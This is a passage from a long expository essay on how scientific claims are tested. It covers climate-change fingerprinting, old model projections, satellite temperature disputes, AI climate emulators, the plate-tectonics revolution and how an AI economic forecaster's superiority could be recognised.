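The forcing alone doesn't determine the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and clouds may change too. In *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967), Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald estimated the warming with a computer model of a single column of air representing the global average. They assumed that relative humidity stays constant, so the air holds more vapour as it warms. Doubling carbon dioxide then raised the temperature by about 2°C, nearly twice as much as when they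 fixed the amount of vapour.

One of their results, for a sky without clouds, is close to today's central estimate of 3°C. But Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, point out that the model left out the extra warming from changes in clouds and from melting ice, and that mistakes in its radiation calculation made up for the omission.

The pattern of warming is better evidence for the model than that number. Manabe and Wetherald predicted that the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, would warm while the stratosphere above it cooled, and that the cooling would increase with height. Extra carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere because it radiates more of that layer's heat to space, whereas a brighter sun would warm both layers.

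Satellites later recorded the predicted pattern. *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer et al., 2023) reports that the air 25 to 50 kilometres up cooled by 1 to 2°C between 1986 and 2022, while the troposphere warmed. Ozone loss is a confounder because it also cooled the stratosphere, but its largest effect was lower down.

### Separating causes by their patterns

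Fingerprint attribution uses such patterns to estimate how much each cause contributed. Researchers simulate the response to each cause separately, then look for the weights that best reproduce what happened:

observed change = β₁ × response to greenhouse gases + β₂ × response to the sun + … + natural variation

Natural variation here means the changes that oceans and winds produce on their own. An invented example in degrees, with natural variation left out, shows why the pattern matters:

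| | Troposphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated response to greenhouse gases | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Simulated response to a brighter sun | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Observed change | +0.6 | −1.4 |

If researchers had only data from the troposphere, the sun alone, with a weight of 1.5, could explain all of the temperature change there. With that weight, however, the stratosphere would have warmed by 0.6 degrees, but it cooled by 1.4. Only a weight of 1 for greenhouse gases and 0.25 for the sun matches both layers.

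Researchers then calculate a confidence interval for each weight. If the interval excludes zero, they say they have detected that cause. If it also includes 1, the simulated response is about the right size. The test can also show that a model responds too strongly. *Multi-model attribution of upper-ocean temperature changes using an isothermal approach* found that models slightly overestimated the human-caused change in the upper ocean, although the interval included 1 for one of the two temperature measures.

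The method uses climate models to supply the pattern for each cause. It usually relies on them for the estimate of natural variation too, because the measured record is short and already includes human influence. Researchers get that estimate from control runs, which are long simulations with no change in greenhouse gases, the sun or volcanoes. If the simulated climate varies less than the real one, the weights will seem more certain than they are. The method can also credit the wrong cause if researchers leave out another cause with a similar pattern.

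Santer and colleagues used nine models and found that cooling in the upper stratosphere was more than ten times as large as the typical 37-year trend in the control runs. Including the upper stratosphere in the comparison made the human fingerprint five times as easy to distinguish from natural variation. The models would have to understate natural variation greatly to reverse that result. They were less accurate about the size of the changes, on average simulating more warming in the troposphere and more cooling in the stratosphere than satellites recorded.

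The signal of human influence is so clear in the stratosphere that people could in principle have detected it long ago. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, asked how early today's instruments would have revealed it if they had been available. Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* gives the date as 1885 for the stratosphere. Warming of the troposphere would have stood out only in the second half of the 20th century.

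### The Pinatubo forecast

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. The eruption was a natural experiment on the whole planet, and climate scientists could predict its effects before they saw them.

James Hansen's group at NASA used its climate model to forecast that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo would cause cooling that began late in 1991 and peaked late in 1992 (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992, *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*). *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in *Science*, puts the predicted cooling at about half a degree. Hansen called the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*.

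After Mount Pinatubo erupted, the world cooled roughly as predicted. Parker, Wilson and colleagues found in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that for several months in mid-1992 the global average was as much as 0.5°C lower at the surface and 0.6°C lower in the troposphere. USGS's *FIRE and MUD* puts the cooling at perhaps as much as 0.4°C over large parts of the Earth. Discover (1994) reports that the coolest point came late in 1992, and that summers in the middle of the continents were noticeably cool, as the model had also predicted. The model underestimated the warmth of the next two northern winters, when changes in the winds brought mild air over the continents.

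Most scientists already expected a large eruption to cool the planet, so the real test was the size and timing of the cooling. Even these are weak evidence about long-term warming, because the haze cleared before the oceans could respond fully. Suppose an eruption reduces the energy reaching Earth by 3 watts per square metre, the loss fades over about a year, and only the top 70 metres of ocean cool. The peak cooling would be about 0.26°C if doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the planet by 1.5°C, and 0.34°C if it eventually warmed the planet by 4.5°C. Tripling the long-term response therefore adds only about a third to the cooling, a difference small enough for other natural variation to hide easily.

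### Seventeen old projections

Testing forecasts of greenhouse warming took decades. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the projections were consistent with observations, meaning the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

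A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its makers assumed. RealClimate (2019) notes that some old models assumed carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020, which was too high. Their projections would have been too warm even with perfect physics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of human-caused forcing:

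implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The result is the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide before the oceans have fully warmed in response. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of those 14 had failed the earlier comparison, and one projection that had passed it now failed.

The best-known case is Hansen's 1988 projection. Its middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because the scenario assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. After adjusting for this difference, the model's warming was about 21% too high (1.54/1.27), which is within the uncertainty.

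A critic could object that the public heard a temperature forecast in 1988 and that scientists are now evaluating a different quantity. The correction also requires an estimate of the real forcing, and uncertainty in that estimate, particularly about the cooling effect of air pollution, widens the intervals and makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent with observations. The average skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change, was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The correction therefore made more projections consistent with observations without making them more accurate on average.

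The correction is still reasonable for testing whether the physics was right. Nobody expected climate modellers to predict treaties or economic growth, and the old papers had published their assumptions, so nobody could change them later. It can also show that a forecast was right by luck. Several models from 1970 and 1975 warmed too much for their forcing, partly because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm, but they also left out every gas except carbon dioxide. These errors offset each other, so the temperature forecasts were good.

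All 17 projections concern the same warming planet, and three come from Hansen's 1988 paper, so they aren't 17 independent tests. But their success is more impressive because the world seemed to have been cooling for decades when scientists made the first ones.

### When satellites and thermometers disagreed

In 1990 Roy Spencer, of NASA, and John Christy, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, published a satellite record of temperatures in the troposphere. For years it showed little or no warming since 1979, while thermometers on the ground showed warming. If the satellites were right, either the thermometers or the models had a serious problem.

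The satellites measured microwaves from oxygen in the air, and researchers converted these to temperatures and joined the records of several satellites. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel pointed out that the satellites had gradually lost height, which created a false cooling trend. Correcting for this alone changed the trend from −0.05 to +0.07°C per decade.

The time of day when the satellites passed over each place also drifted slightly over the years. Someone who read a garden thermometer at 2 p.m. in the first year and at 6 p.m. in the last would record a cooling that never happened. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that the Alabama team's correction for this drift had the wrong sign. Spencer and Christy acknowledged the mistake, and fixing it raised their warming trend from about 0.09 to 0.12°C per decade.

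More analysis of the same measurements settled most of this dispute because the errors were in things like a satellite's height, which researchers could check without knowing anything about the climate. The gold in the US trade figures was a similar case. Santer and colleagues note that two groups' first estimates for the upper stratosphere also differed markedly but have since moved closer together.

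Some disagreement remains over the size of the warming trend in the troposphere, and over why models have simulated more warming there than satellites have measured. *Tropospheric Warming Over The Past Two Decades* rejects the claim that satellites show warming levelling off. It also warns that a small change in the starting year can considerably alter a trend measured over one or two decades.

### How much warming from a doubling?

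Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave the same range in 2013, even though models had improved greatly by then.

The main difficulty is feedbacks, the changes that warming causes and that then add to it or reduce it. Without them, each degree of warming would send about 3.2 more watts per square metre to space. Feedbacks lower that figure, and the planet warms until the extra heat loss equals the forcing:

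sensitivity = 3.7 / (3.2 − feedbacks)

If feedbacks total 2.0, the sensitivity is 3.1°C. Reducing the total by 0.4 lowers the sensitivity to 2.3°C, but increasing the total by 0.4 raises the sensitivity to 4.6°C. A modest uncertainty about clouds therefore makes high values especially hard to rule out.

In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity by combining studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and evidence of past climates, such as the last ice age. They calculated how well each possible sensitivity agreed with all of this evidence. A sensitivity of 1.5°C would require clouds to counteract warming in a way that observations don't support, and would make it hard to explain how cold the ice age was. A very high sensitivity would have made the ice age colder than it seems to have been. Their central range, with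 a 66% probability, was 2.6 to 3.9°C. The IPCC's 2021 report gave 2.5 to 4.0°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

Combining evidence helps less when the errors are correlated, as they were in the COVID-19 models, so Sherwood's team had to judge how much its lines of evidence overlapped. For instance, researchers use climate models to interpret both ice-age and modern temperatures.

The IPCC also stopped treating the spread of model results as its main guide. Some of the newest models had sensitivities above 5°C, which other evidence made unlikely. Being more detailed than their predecessors didn't alone make these models' sensitivities more believable.

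### Has warming accelerated?

Global temperatures set records in 2023 and 2024, and scientists disagree about what the jump means. Hansen argues that warming has accelerated and that climate sensitivity is about 4.5°C, well above the IPCC's best estimate. In his view, pollution had been offsetting more of the greenhouse warming than most scientists thought, and cleaner shipping fuel has reduced that effect since 2020.

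Detecting an acceleration in warming takes time. If yearly temperatures vary by about 0.1°C around a straight trend, a trend measured over ten years has a standard error of 0.11°C per decade, so an increase in the warming rate from 0.2 to 0.3°C per decade would be hard to tell from chance. After 20 years, the standard error falls to 0.04°C per decade, and the same increase would be fairly clear.

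In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues found no statistically detectable surge in warming in the surface temperature record. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf later subtracted the estimated effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and found a statistically significant acceleration. An adjustment that halved the yearly variation would also halve the standard error of the trend, but the result would then depend on whether the adjustment removed the right amount.

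An acceleration in warming wouldn't by itself prove Hansen right about climate sensitivity, because less pollution, a change in clouds or stronger feedbacks could each speed up warming for a while. These causes imply different temperatures later in the century.

### Assessment, agreement and dissent

The IPCC relies on volunteer scientists to review published research and does none of its own. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who received about 78,000 comments. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, with scientists present to reject changes that the evidence doesn't support. This makes the summary cautious and slow to produce, and critics complain of political influence. Readers can check the summary against the evidence in the longer chapters, which delegates don't rewrite.

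Authors must also use agreed definitions for words that express probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. The IPCC called it likely in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. In its 2021 report, it called human influence on warming unequivocal. *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, in that report, includes Hausfather and colleagues' comparison.

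Surveys of the literature find very wide agreement on the cause of recent warming. In 2004 Naomi Oreskes, who had earlier argued that nobody can prove a model of the Earth true, read 928 abstracts on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined nearly 12,000 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Critics objected to leaving out the two-thirds, although a paper on glacier movement, for example, has little reason to mention the cause of warming. Such counts measure what scientists think and add no new evidence about the atmosphere. Papers that rely on the same models and temperature records also can't be counted as independent findings.

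Dissent continues, sometimes with government support. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five critics of mainstream climate science, including Christy and Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models exaggerate the warming and that it will do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. More than 85 scientists answered with a review of over 400 pages, in which they accused the five critics of citing evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies.

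One dispute concerned the stratosphere. In *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (2026), Santer, Solomon and colleagues say that the Department of Energy report wrongly denied that satellites clearly show the human fingerprint. The lower stratosphere did cool less in the early 21st century, but models can reproduce that change. Recovering ozone warms this layer and offsets part of the cooling from carbon dioxide, so the slower cooling doesn't contradict the 1967 prediction. The critics had better support on the troposphere, where Santer's own 2023 comparison had shown that models warmed too much. That is a reason to doubt the models' exact numbers, but it doesn't explain what else could warm the troposphere while the stratosphere cools.

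### Learned models in a warmer world

Machine-learning models have begun to simulate the climate in addition to the weather. Google's NeuralGCM combines equations for air motion with a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a neural network for the whole atmosphere. Both can learn from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that most machine-learning weather models use.

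AI emulators reproduce much of the recent climate. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) found that NeuralGCM matched or outperformed physics-based models overall on regional temperature and humidity trends. Like the physics-based models, it missed the drying of the US Southwest and South America. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reported that a newer version of ACE2 stayed within 0.05°C of the observed global warming from 1940 to 2020 and ran for 1,000 simulated years without breaking down.

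These models simulate only the atmosphere, and researchers supply the sea temperatures. Since the oceans cover most of the planet, much of the warming is an input to the models. To make a forecast for 2080, researchers would have to predict how much the oceans warm.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) put eight learned models through the same tests. The models were trained on data from 1979 to 2014 and tested on data from 2015 to 2024. The researchers withheld carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises steadily. A network might use the concentration to identify the year, and then match that year to a particular El Niño, without learning what carbon dioxide does.

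Most of the learned models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than a physics-based model did, though the physics-based model hadn't been trained on ERA5. The researchers then raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 and 4°C, which took the learned models far outside their training data.

| Models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions), DLESyM | Captured fairly well | Land warms more than the sea, as in the physics-based model |
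| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | General warming, without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Captured less well | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

Physics gives good reason to think that land wouldn't cool if every ocean warmed by 4°C. The three models that predicted this cooling had also done worse on recent warming, so their historical results were some indication of the problem. But the two ArchesWeather models passed the historical test and still didn't predict the extra warming over land. DLESyM's good result on recent warming is slightly less certain because its training data included the first year and a half of the test period.

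Henn and colleagues think ACE2.1 probably underestimated past warming because it lacked carbon dioxide as an input, since a similar version with that input did better. The improvement doesn't prove that the network learned the physics, because carbon dioxide and temperature rose together throughout the record. A network could learn that correlation and still respond wrongly if one changed without the other. Nobody can check the 4°C experiment against observations, so the researchers compared its results with physics-based models and theory.

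Accurate weather forecasts don't solve this problem. Suppose a model gains 1 watt per square metre too much energy. If all of it stayed in the air, the air would warm by only about 0.08°C in ten days, too little to notice among the ordinary errors of a ten-day forecast. If the error lasted for decades, the simulated planet would eventually become about 0.8°C too warm, assuming the sensitivity of 3.1°C from the earlier example. Weather forecasters also restart from new observations every few hours, which removes the accumulated error, but a simulation of 2080 has no observations to restart from. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that models trained on past weather can't be expected to work automatically in future climates.

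Researchers can instead train a network on physics-based simulations of warmer worlds. One version of ACE2 learned from simulations with one, two and four times the present amount of carbon dioxide. It can produce many warm-climate simulations with little computing power. But if the physics-based model has the wrong climate sensitivity, the network will learn the same error.

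## Plate tectonics and the data that ended the dispute over continental drift

Geologists, like climate scientists, have only one Earth to study, and most of what they want to explain happened millions of years ago. They argued for about half a century over whether the continents had moved. Then, in the late 1960s, new measurements of the sea floor and of earthquakes persuaded most of them within a few years.

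According to plate tectonics, the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move a few centimetres a year and carry the continents with them. New sea floor forms where plates separate, and old sea floor sinks back into the Earth in some places where plates meet.

### Wegener's evidence

In 1910 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener noticed in a new atlas that the sea floor has a similar shape off the facing coasts of Africa and South America. As O'Hara (2018) recounts, he soon came across geological and fossil evidence that the two continents had once been connected. In 1912 he proposed that they had moved apart.

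Rock formations match along the two coasts. Fossils of the plant *Glossopteris* occur in South America, Africa, Antarctica, India and Australia, according to Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory*. Drift could also explain why ancient ice sheets left traces in places that are now hot, since a continent could have moved from one climate zone to another.

The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had already explained the fossils by suggesting that land once joined the southern continents and later sank to become ocean floor. But gravity measurements indicated that continents float on denser material, much as ice floats on water. This balance, called isostasy, would prevent a whole continent from simply sinking. Wegener's theory of drift could explain the old connection without requiring land to sink.

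### The critics' case

The critics' best objection was that no known force seemed strong enough to move a continent. Wegener suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Earthquake waves also travelled through the rock below the continents as they would through a rigid solid.

Supporters of drift could answer part of this. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, so the rock beneath it must be able to flow slowly. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that rock could be rigid during an earthquake and still flow under steady pressure. He proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer below the crust, and that these currents carry the continents. Geologists now accept a version of this idea, but Holmes had no way to detect the currents.

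Wegener also tried to measure drift directly. He compared old and new measurements of Greenland's longitude and concluded that the island was moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year. The real figure is about two centimetres a year, and his result came from errors in the measurements.

Historians disagree about how much the lack of a mechanism for drift mattered. Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that this was not why the theory failed, since geologists debated several mechanisms and many thought Holmes had found the right one. But the geophysicist Fred Vine, in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor* (1966), called the lack of a plausible mechanism one of the main obstacles throughout the controversy. Both could be right, because Oreskes is mainly explaining why Americans were so much more hostile to drift than Europeans.

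She attributes their hostility partly to different standards of evidence. American geologists thought a careful scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the observations, but Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and then looked for support. They also used the present as a guide to the past, for example when they inferred an ancient climate from the kinds of fossil animals in the rocks. Moving continents threatened to make such inferences unreliable.

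American geologists also had a successful model that conflicted with drift. John Hayford and William Bowie assumed that mountains float because the rock beneath them is less dense, and used this assumption to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. Moving continents would compress the crust and thicken it in places, which didn't fit their model. The predictions were good evidence that mountains float, but a theory in which mountains float because their crust is thicker could also explain this.

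### Why more fossils didn't settle it

In 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis revived the idea of land connections in a form that didn't require a continent to sink. They proposed that narrow strips of land, like today's Panama, had risen between the continents and later subsided. Oreskes points out that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain.

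Drift and land bridges both implied that the same plants and animals would appear on both sides of an ocean, so another matching fossil didn't help geologists choose between them. If a match linked two more continents, someone could propose another bridge. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a large collection of evidence for drift, but it had little effect in North America.

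The traces of ancient ice were harder to explain with a land bridge, because it wouldn't have moved a continent to a colder climate. But NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of this evidence was. Henry Frankel, a philosopher who wrote a history of the controversy, argued that it lasted because each side kept finding serious difficulties in the other's theory and couldn't resolve the ones in its own.

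New evidence came in the 1950s from magnetism in rocks on land. When lava cools, its minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, from which geophysicists can work out where the magnetic pole was. Rocks of the same age from Europe and North America gave different positions for the pole. The Earth could have had only one north magnetic pole at the time, so the continents must have moved relative to each other. BCcampus' *Geological Renaissance of the Mid-20th Century* says this evidence persuaded the British geophysicist Keith Runcorn to support drift in 1956.

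Most geologists weren't persuaded. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites two explanations from historians. Ursula Marvin thought most geologists didn't know enough about rock magnetism to appreciate the result, while Homer Le Grand suggested they were waiting because the specialists disagreed among themselves.

### Stripes on the sea floor

After the Second World War, echo soundings from ships showed that a chain of underwater ridges runs through the world's oceans. The American geologist Harry Hess proposed that hot rock rises at these ridges and forms new sea floor, which moves away on both sides. He called his 1962 paper "an essay in geopoetry", according to Laj.

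Hess's idea became testable when researchers combined it with magnetic reversals. The Earth's magnetic field has often switched direction, and during the reversed periods a compass needle would have pointed south. If lava cools at a ridge while the field keeps switching, the sea floor should consist of long stripes magnetised in alternating directions.

Vine and Matthews proposed this in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges* (1963), after the British survey ship HMS *Owen* mapped part of a ridge in the Indian Ocean. When they assumed that all the rock there was magnetised in today's direction, the field they calculated looked little like the measurements. They got a better match by assuming blocks about 20 kilometres wide, magnetised in alternating directions. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper as too speculative,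 according to the Geological Survey of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*.

Geologists could work out the dates of the reversals without any data from the sea floor, by measuring the radioactive decay of potassium in lava on land. A stripe's distance from the ridge then gives the speed of spreading. Suppose a ship finds the edge of the central stripe 35 kilometres from the ridge. Geologists now date the most recent lasting reversal to 0.78 million years ago, so:

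speed = 35 km / 0.78 million years ≈ 45 km per million years = 45 mm a year

That is the speed on one side of the ridge. If the other side moves equally fast, the two plates separate at about 90 millimetres a year, and a matching edge should lie 35 kilometres from the ridge on that side.

### From a weak hypothesis to a strong one

Vine later admitted that he and Matthews had very little concrete evidence in 1963. They hadn't mentioned symmetry in their paper, although Vine described it in 1966 as an obvious consequence of their hypothesis. Critics had said that the stripes in the north-east Pacific didn't run parallel to any known ridge, and that ridges elsewhere had no stripes except the central one.

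Early attempts to match stripes to reversals were not very convincing either. In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson used the dates then available for a ridge off Vancouver Island, and found that the sea floor would have had to spread at a very erratic speed. Researchers then found a brief episode of normal magnetism, about 0.9 million years ago, in lava on land and in deep-sea sediment, and got a better date for the latest long reversal. With these corrections, the spreading speed was much steadier. Vine noted that he and Wilson could have predicted the missing episode if they had trusted their hypothesis more.

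The clearest stripes came from the research ship *Eltanin*, which crossed a ridge in the South Pacific in 1965. Pitman and Heirtzler (1966), in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, printed one of the ship's magnetic profiles, Eltanin-19, below its mirror image. The two matched even in small details. According to Malinverno, the symmetry was clear to nearly 500 kilometres from the ridge, compared with about 100 in earlier work.

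Pitman and Heirtzler then ran a harder test. They matched the stripes near the ridge to the known reversals of the past 3.4 million years, which gave a spreading speed of 45 millimetres a year on each side. Assuming this speed had been constant, they used the more distant stripes to infer the dates of older reversals. If they were right, the same sequence should appear in the North Atlantic, at the Reykjanes Ridge near Iceland, but with the stripes closer together because the sea floor there spreads at only about 10 millimetres a year. The table gives the expected distances for five of the reversals.

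| Reversal, millions of years ago | Source of the date | Distance from the Pacific ridge | Distance from the Reykjanes Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Known reversals | 32 km | 7 km |
| 2.40 | Known reversals | 108 km | 24 km |
| 3.40 | Known reversals | 153 km | 34 km |
| 5.74 | Pacific stripes | 258 km | 57 km |
| 8.84 | Pacific stripes | 398 km | 88 km |

The calculated pattern fit the measurements at Reykjanes well, especially on the eastern side of the ridge. Pitman and Heirtzler judged the fit by eye and reported no statistical test. But they had needed to adjust only one number, the speed, to line up a long sequence of stripes in another ocean. Vine and Matthews had accepted in 1963 that blocks of strongly and weakly magnetic rock could also produce stripes, but this did not explain why the stripes would be symmetrical or match reversals dated on land.

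### Earthquakes that slipped the other way

The ridges are broken into segments, and long cracks called fracture zones run between them. For example, a ridge that runs from north to south might have its southern segment 300 kilometres further east than its northern one. The older explanation was that the ridge had once been straight and that the southern side of the fracture zone had moved east.

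In 1965 Wilson proposed that the segments had never been in line and that sea floor moves away from each segment in both directions. Between the two segments, the sea floor would therefore move east on the north side of the crack and west on the south side, the opposite of the older prediction. Beyond the segments, both sides would move the same way, so there should be few earthquakes there. Wilson called this kind of crack a transform fault.

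Sykes (1967) tested the prediction in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*. The first wave from an earthquake pushes the ground away from the source at some recording stations and pulls it towards the source at others, and the pattern shows how the fault slipped. All ten of the earthquakes he studied on fracture zones had slipped as Wilson predicted, whereas the older explanation predicted that none would. If both directions of slip had been equally likely, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 1,024.

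The wave pattern alone always fits two possible faults at right angles to each other. In every case, one of the two ran along the fracture zone, so Sykes reasonably chose that one. He also confirmed that earthquakes on fracture zones happen almost entirely between the ridge segments, though he had noticed this before Wilson published.

William Stauder and G. A. Bollinger had earlier analysed seven of the 17 earthquakes in Sykes's study, and most of their results were similar to his. But Sykes says they hadn't noticed that the earthquakes with sideways slip were on fracture zones. They had good data, but the pattern was easier to see with a theory that predicted it.

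### Instruments built for other purposes

Military spending funded much of the evidence. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund both the 1963 paper by Vine and Matthews and the *Eltanin* study, and the US Naval Oceanographic Office had surveyed the Reykjanes Ridge from the air. Navies wanted to know more about the ocean because submarines operated in it.

Sykes's main source was a network of more than 125 standardised earthquake stations, which the US government had set up in the early 1960s to help detect underground nuclear tests. Fewer than 1% of the readings in Sykes's study contradicted the published result, compared with 15% to 20% in many earlier studies.

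Nobody built the network or surveyed Reykjanes to prove that continents move, so supporters of drift probably did not choose the measurements to favour their view. Better instruments have also helped to end narrower disputes, and better knowledge of the instruments helped to end the dispute over satellite temperature records.

### How sudden was the conversion?

Pitman recalls that most of his colleagues at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York welcomed the Eltanin-19 profile, but some reacted badly. In April 1967 Science News reported that drift, a theory "often considered amusing but rarely important", seemed about to start a revolution in geology. By 1968 researchers had found symmetrical stripes in the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian oceans and had described the movements of whole plates mathematically. Oreskes writes that plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences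 by the early 1970s.

Most geologists had accepted continental drift before anyone could reliably measure a continent moving. Researchers began making these measurements in the 1980s, using satellites, and radio telescopes on different continents. The speeds they found generally agree well with those calculated from the magnetic stripes, although the stripes record averages over hundreds of thousands of years or more.

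Some historians think the usual story, in which geologists rejected drift and then suddenly accepted it, is too simple. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the common view that a 1926 symposium turned American geologists against Wegener, and argues that the papers presented there didn't justify rejecting drift. Many geologists in Europe and the Southern Hemisphere had taken drift seriously long before the 1960s. Oreskes emphasises that the final theory was the work of more than two dozen scientists, according to Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*. Some scientists never accepted the theory, including Jeffreys, who was still an opponent when he died in 1989.

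### Why economics is different

Ten earthquakes were enough for Sykes because the two theories predicted opposite results. In the earlier example of two economic forecasters, it took 435 quarters to detect the difference because one was only slightly better than the other. Even after decades of argument, rival theories can be easy to separate if someone finds a measurement on which they disagree sharply and nobody yet knows the result. This would also apply to a theory that an AI system proposed.

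Economists can look for such measurements too, but they have less to discover in old records. The sea floor had preserved its stripes for millions of years, and they didn't change when Vine and Matthews published their hypothesis. Firms and households may behave differently once they hear about a new theory or policy. Better data, such as daily card payments, can show in more detail what people did, but not what they would have done in 2008 under a different interest rate.

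Geologists were also trying to explain past events, whereas governments usually ask economists to predict future ones. Plate tectonics explains why California has large earthquakes, but geologists still can't predict the year of the next one.

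## Could a better AI model be recognised as better?

A company might one day claim that its AI model understands the economy better than any economist. This could mean that the model forecasts better, that its policy advice works better, or that its theory of the economy is right. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others, so each claim needs its own evidence. The Phillips curves of the 1960s forecast fairly well but were a bad guide to policy. A correct theory can also forecast poorly if a central bank has already offset the predictable changes.

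| Evidence | What it can test | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts of growth, inflation and recessions | Forecasting | Years to decades |
| Many smaller live forecasts | Forecasting, mostly of ordinary events | Months to a few years |
| Sealed predictions of natural experiments | Advice on similar policies | A year or more for each policy change |
| Predictions about data nobody has collected | Theory, where rivals disagree | As long as collection takes |
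| Trials in simulated worlds | Ability to find a known mechanism | Hours or days |

### Fifty-five questions a quarter

In the earlier example of two economic forecasters whose typical errors differed by about 5%, finding the better one took 435 independent comparisons, or 109 years of quarterly figures. Suppose an AI model and a team of economists instead answer 55 questions a quarter, on things like house prices in Ohio or job openings in nursing. If the gap between them is the same size on these questions, they need:

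435 / 55 ≈ 8 quarters

Two years is a practical wait, but it assumes that the questions are independent. With n questions in a quarter and a correlation of r between the results of any two comparisons:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0.1, the 55 questions are worth only 8.6, and the wait grows to about 13 years.

AI models can also make such similar forecasts that a contest barely distinguishes between them. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. They picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so they differed on only about eight. None did better than the betting market on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened.

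A model's skill on small questions must also carry over to rare crises. Someone who predicted every quarter since 1945 that no US recession would begin in the next quarter would have been right about 96% of the time but missed every recession. Similarly, a model could predict house prices and job openings very well in calm years, and we still wouldn't know how it performs in a banking panic.

Two years is also a long time for an AI model to stay in use. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the record covers several models, and a new version could be worse than the last at some of the questions. ECMWF needed only two months to detect a similar drop in the quality of its learned weather forecasts.

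### The live record in 2026

ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Half of each system's score comes from questions generated from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

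*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, ranked the superforecasters first and AI entries second and third. By July 2026 the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of whether the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. Three other entries, from xAI and Google DeepMind, had p-values of about 0.15. These tests found no clear difference in accuracy, but they do not show that no difference exists.

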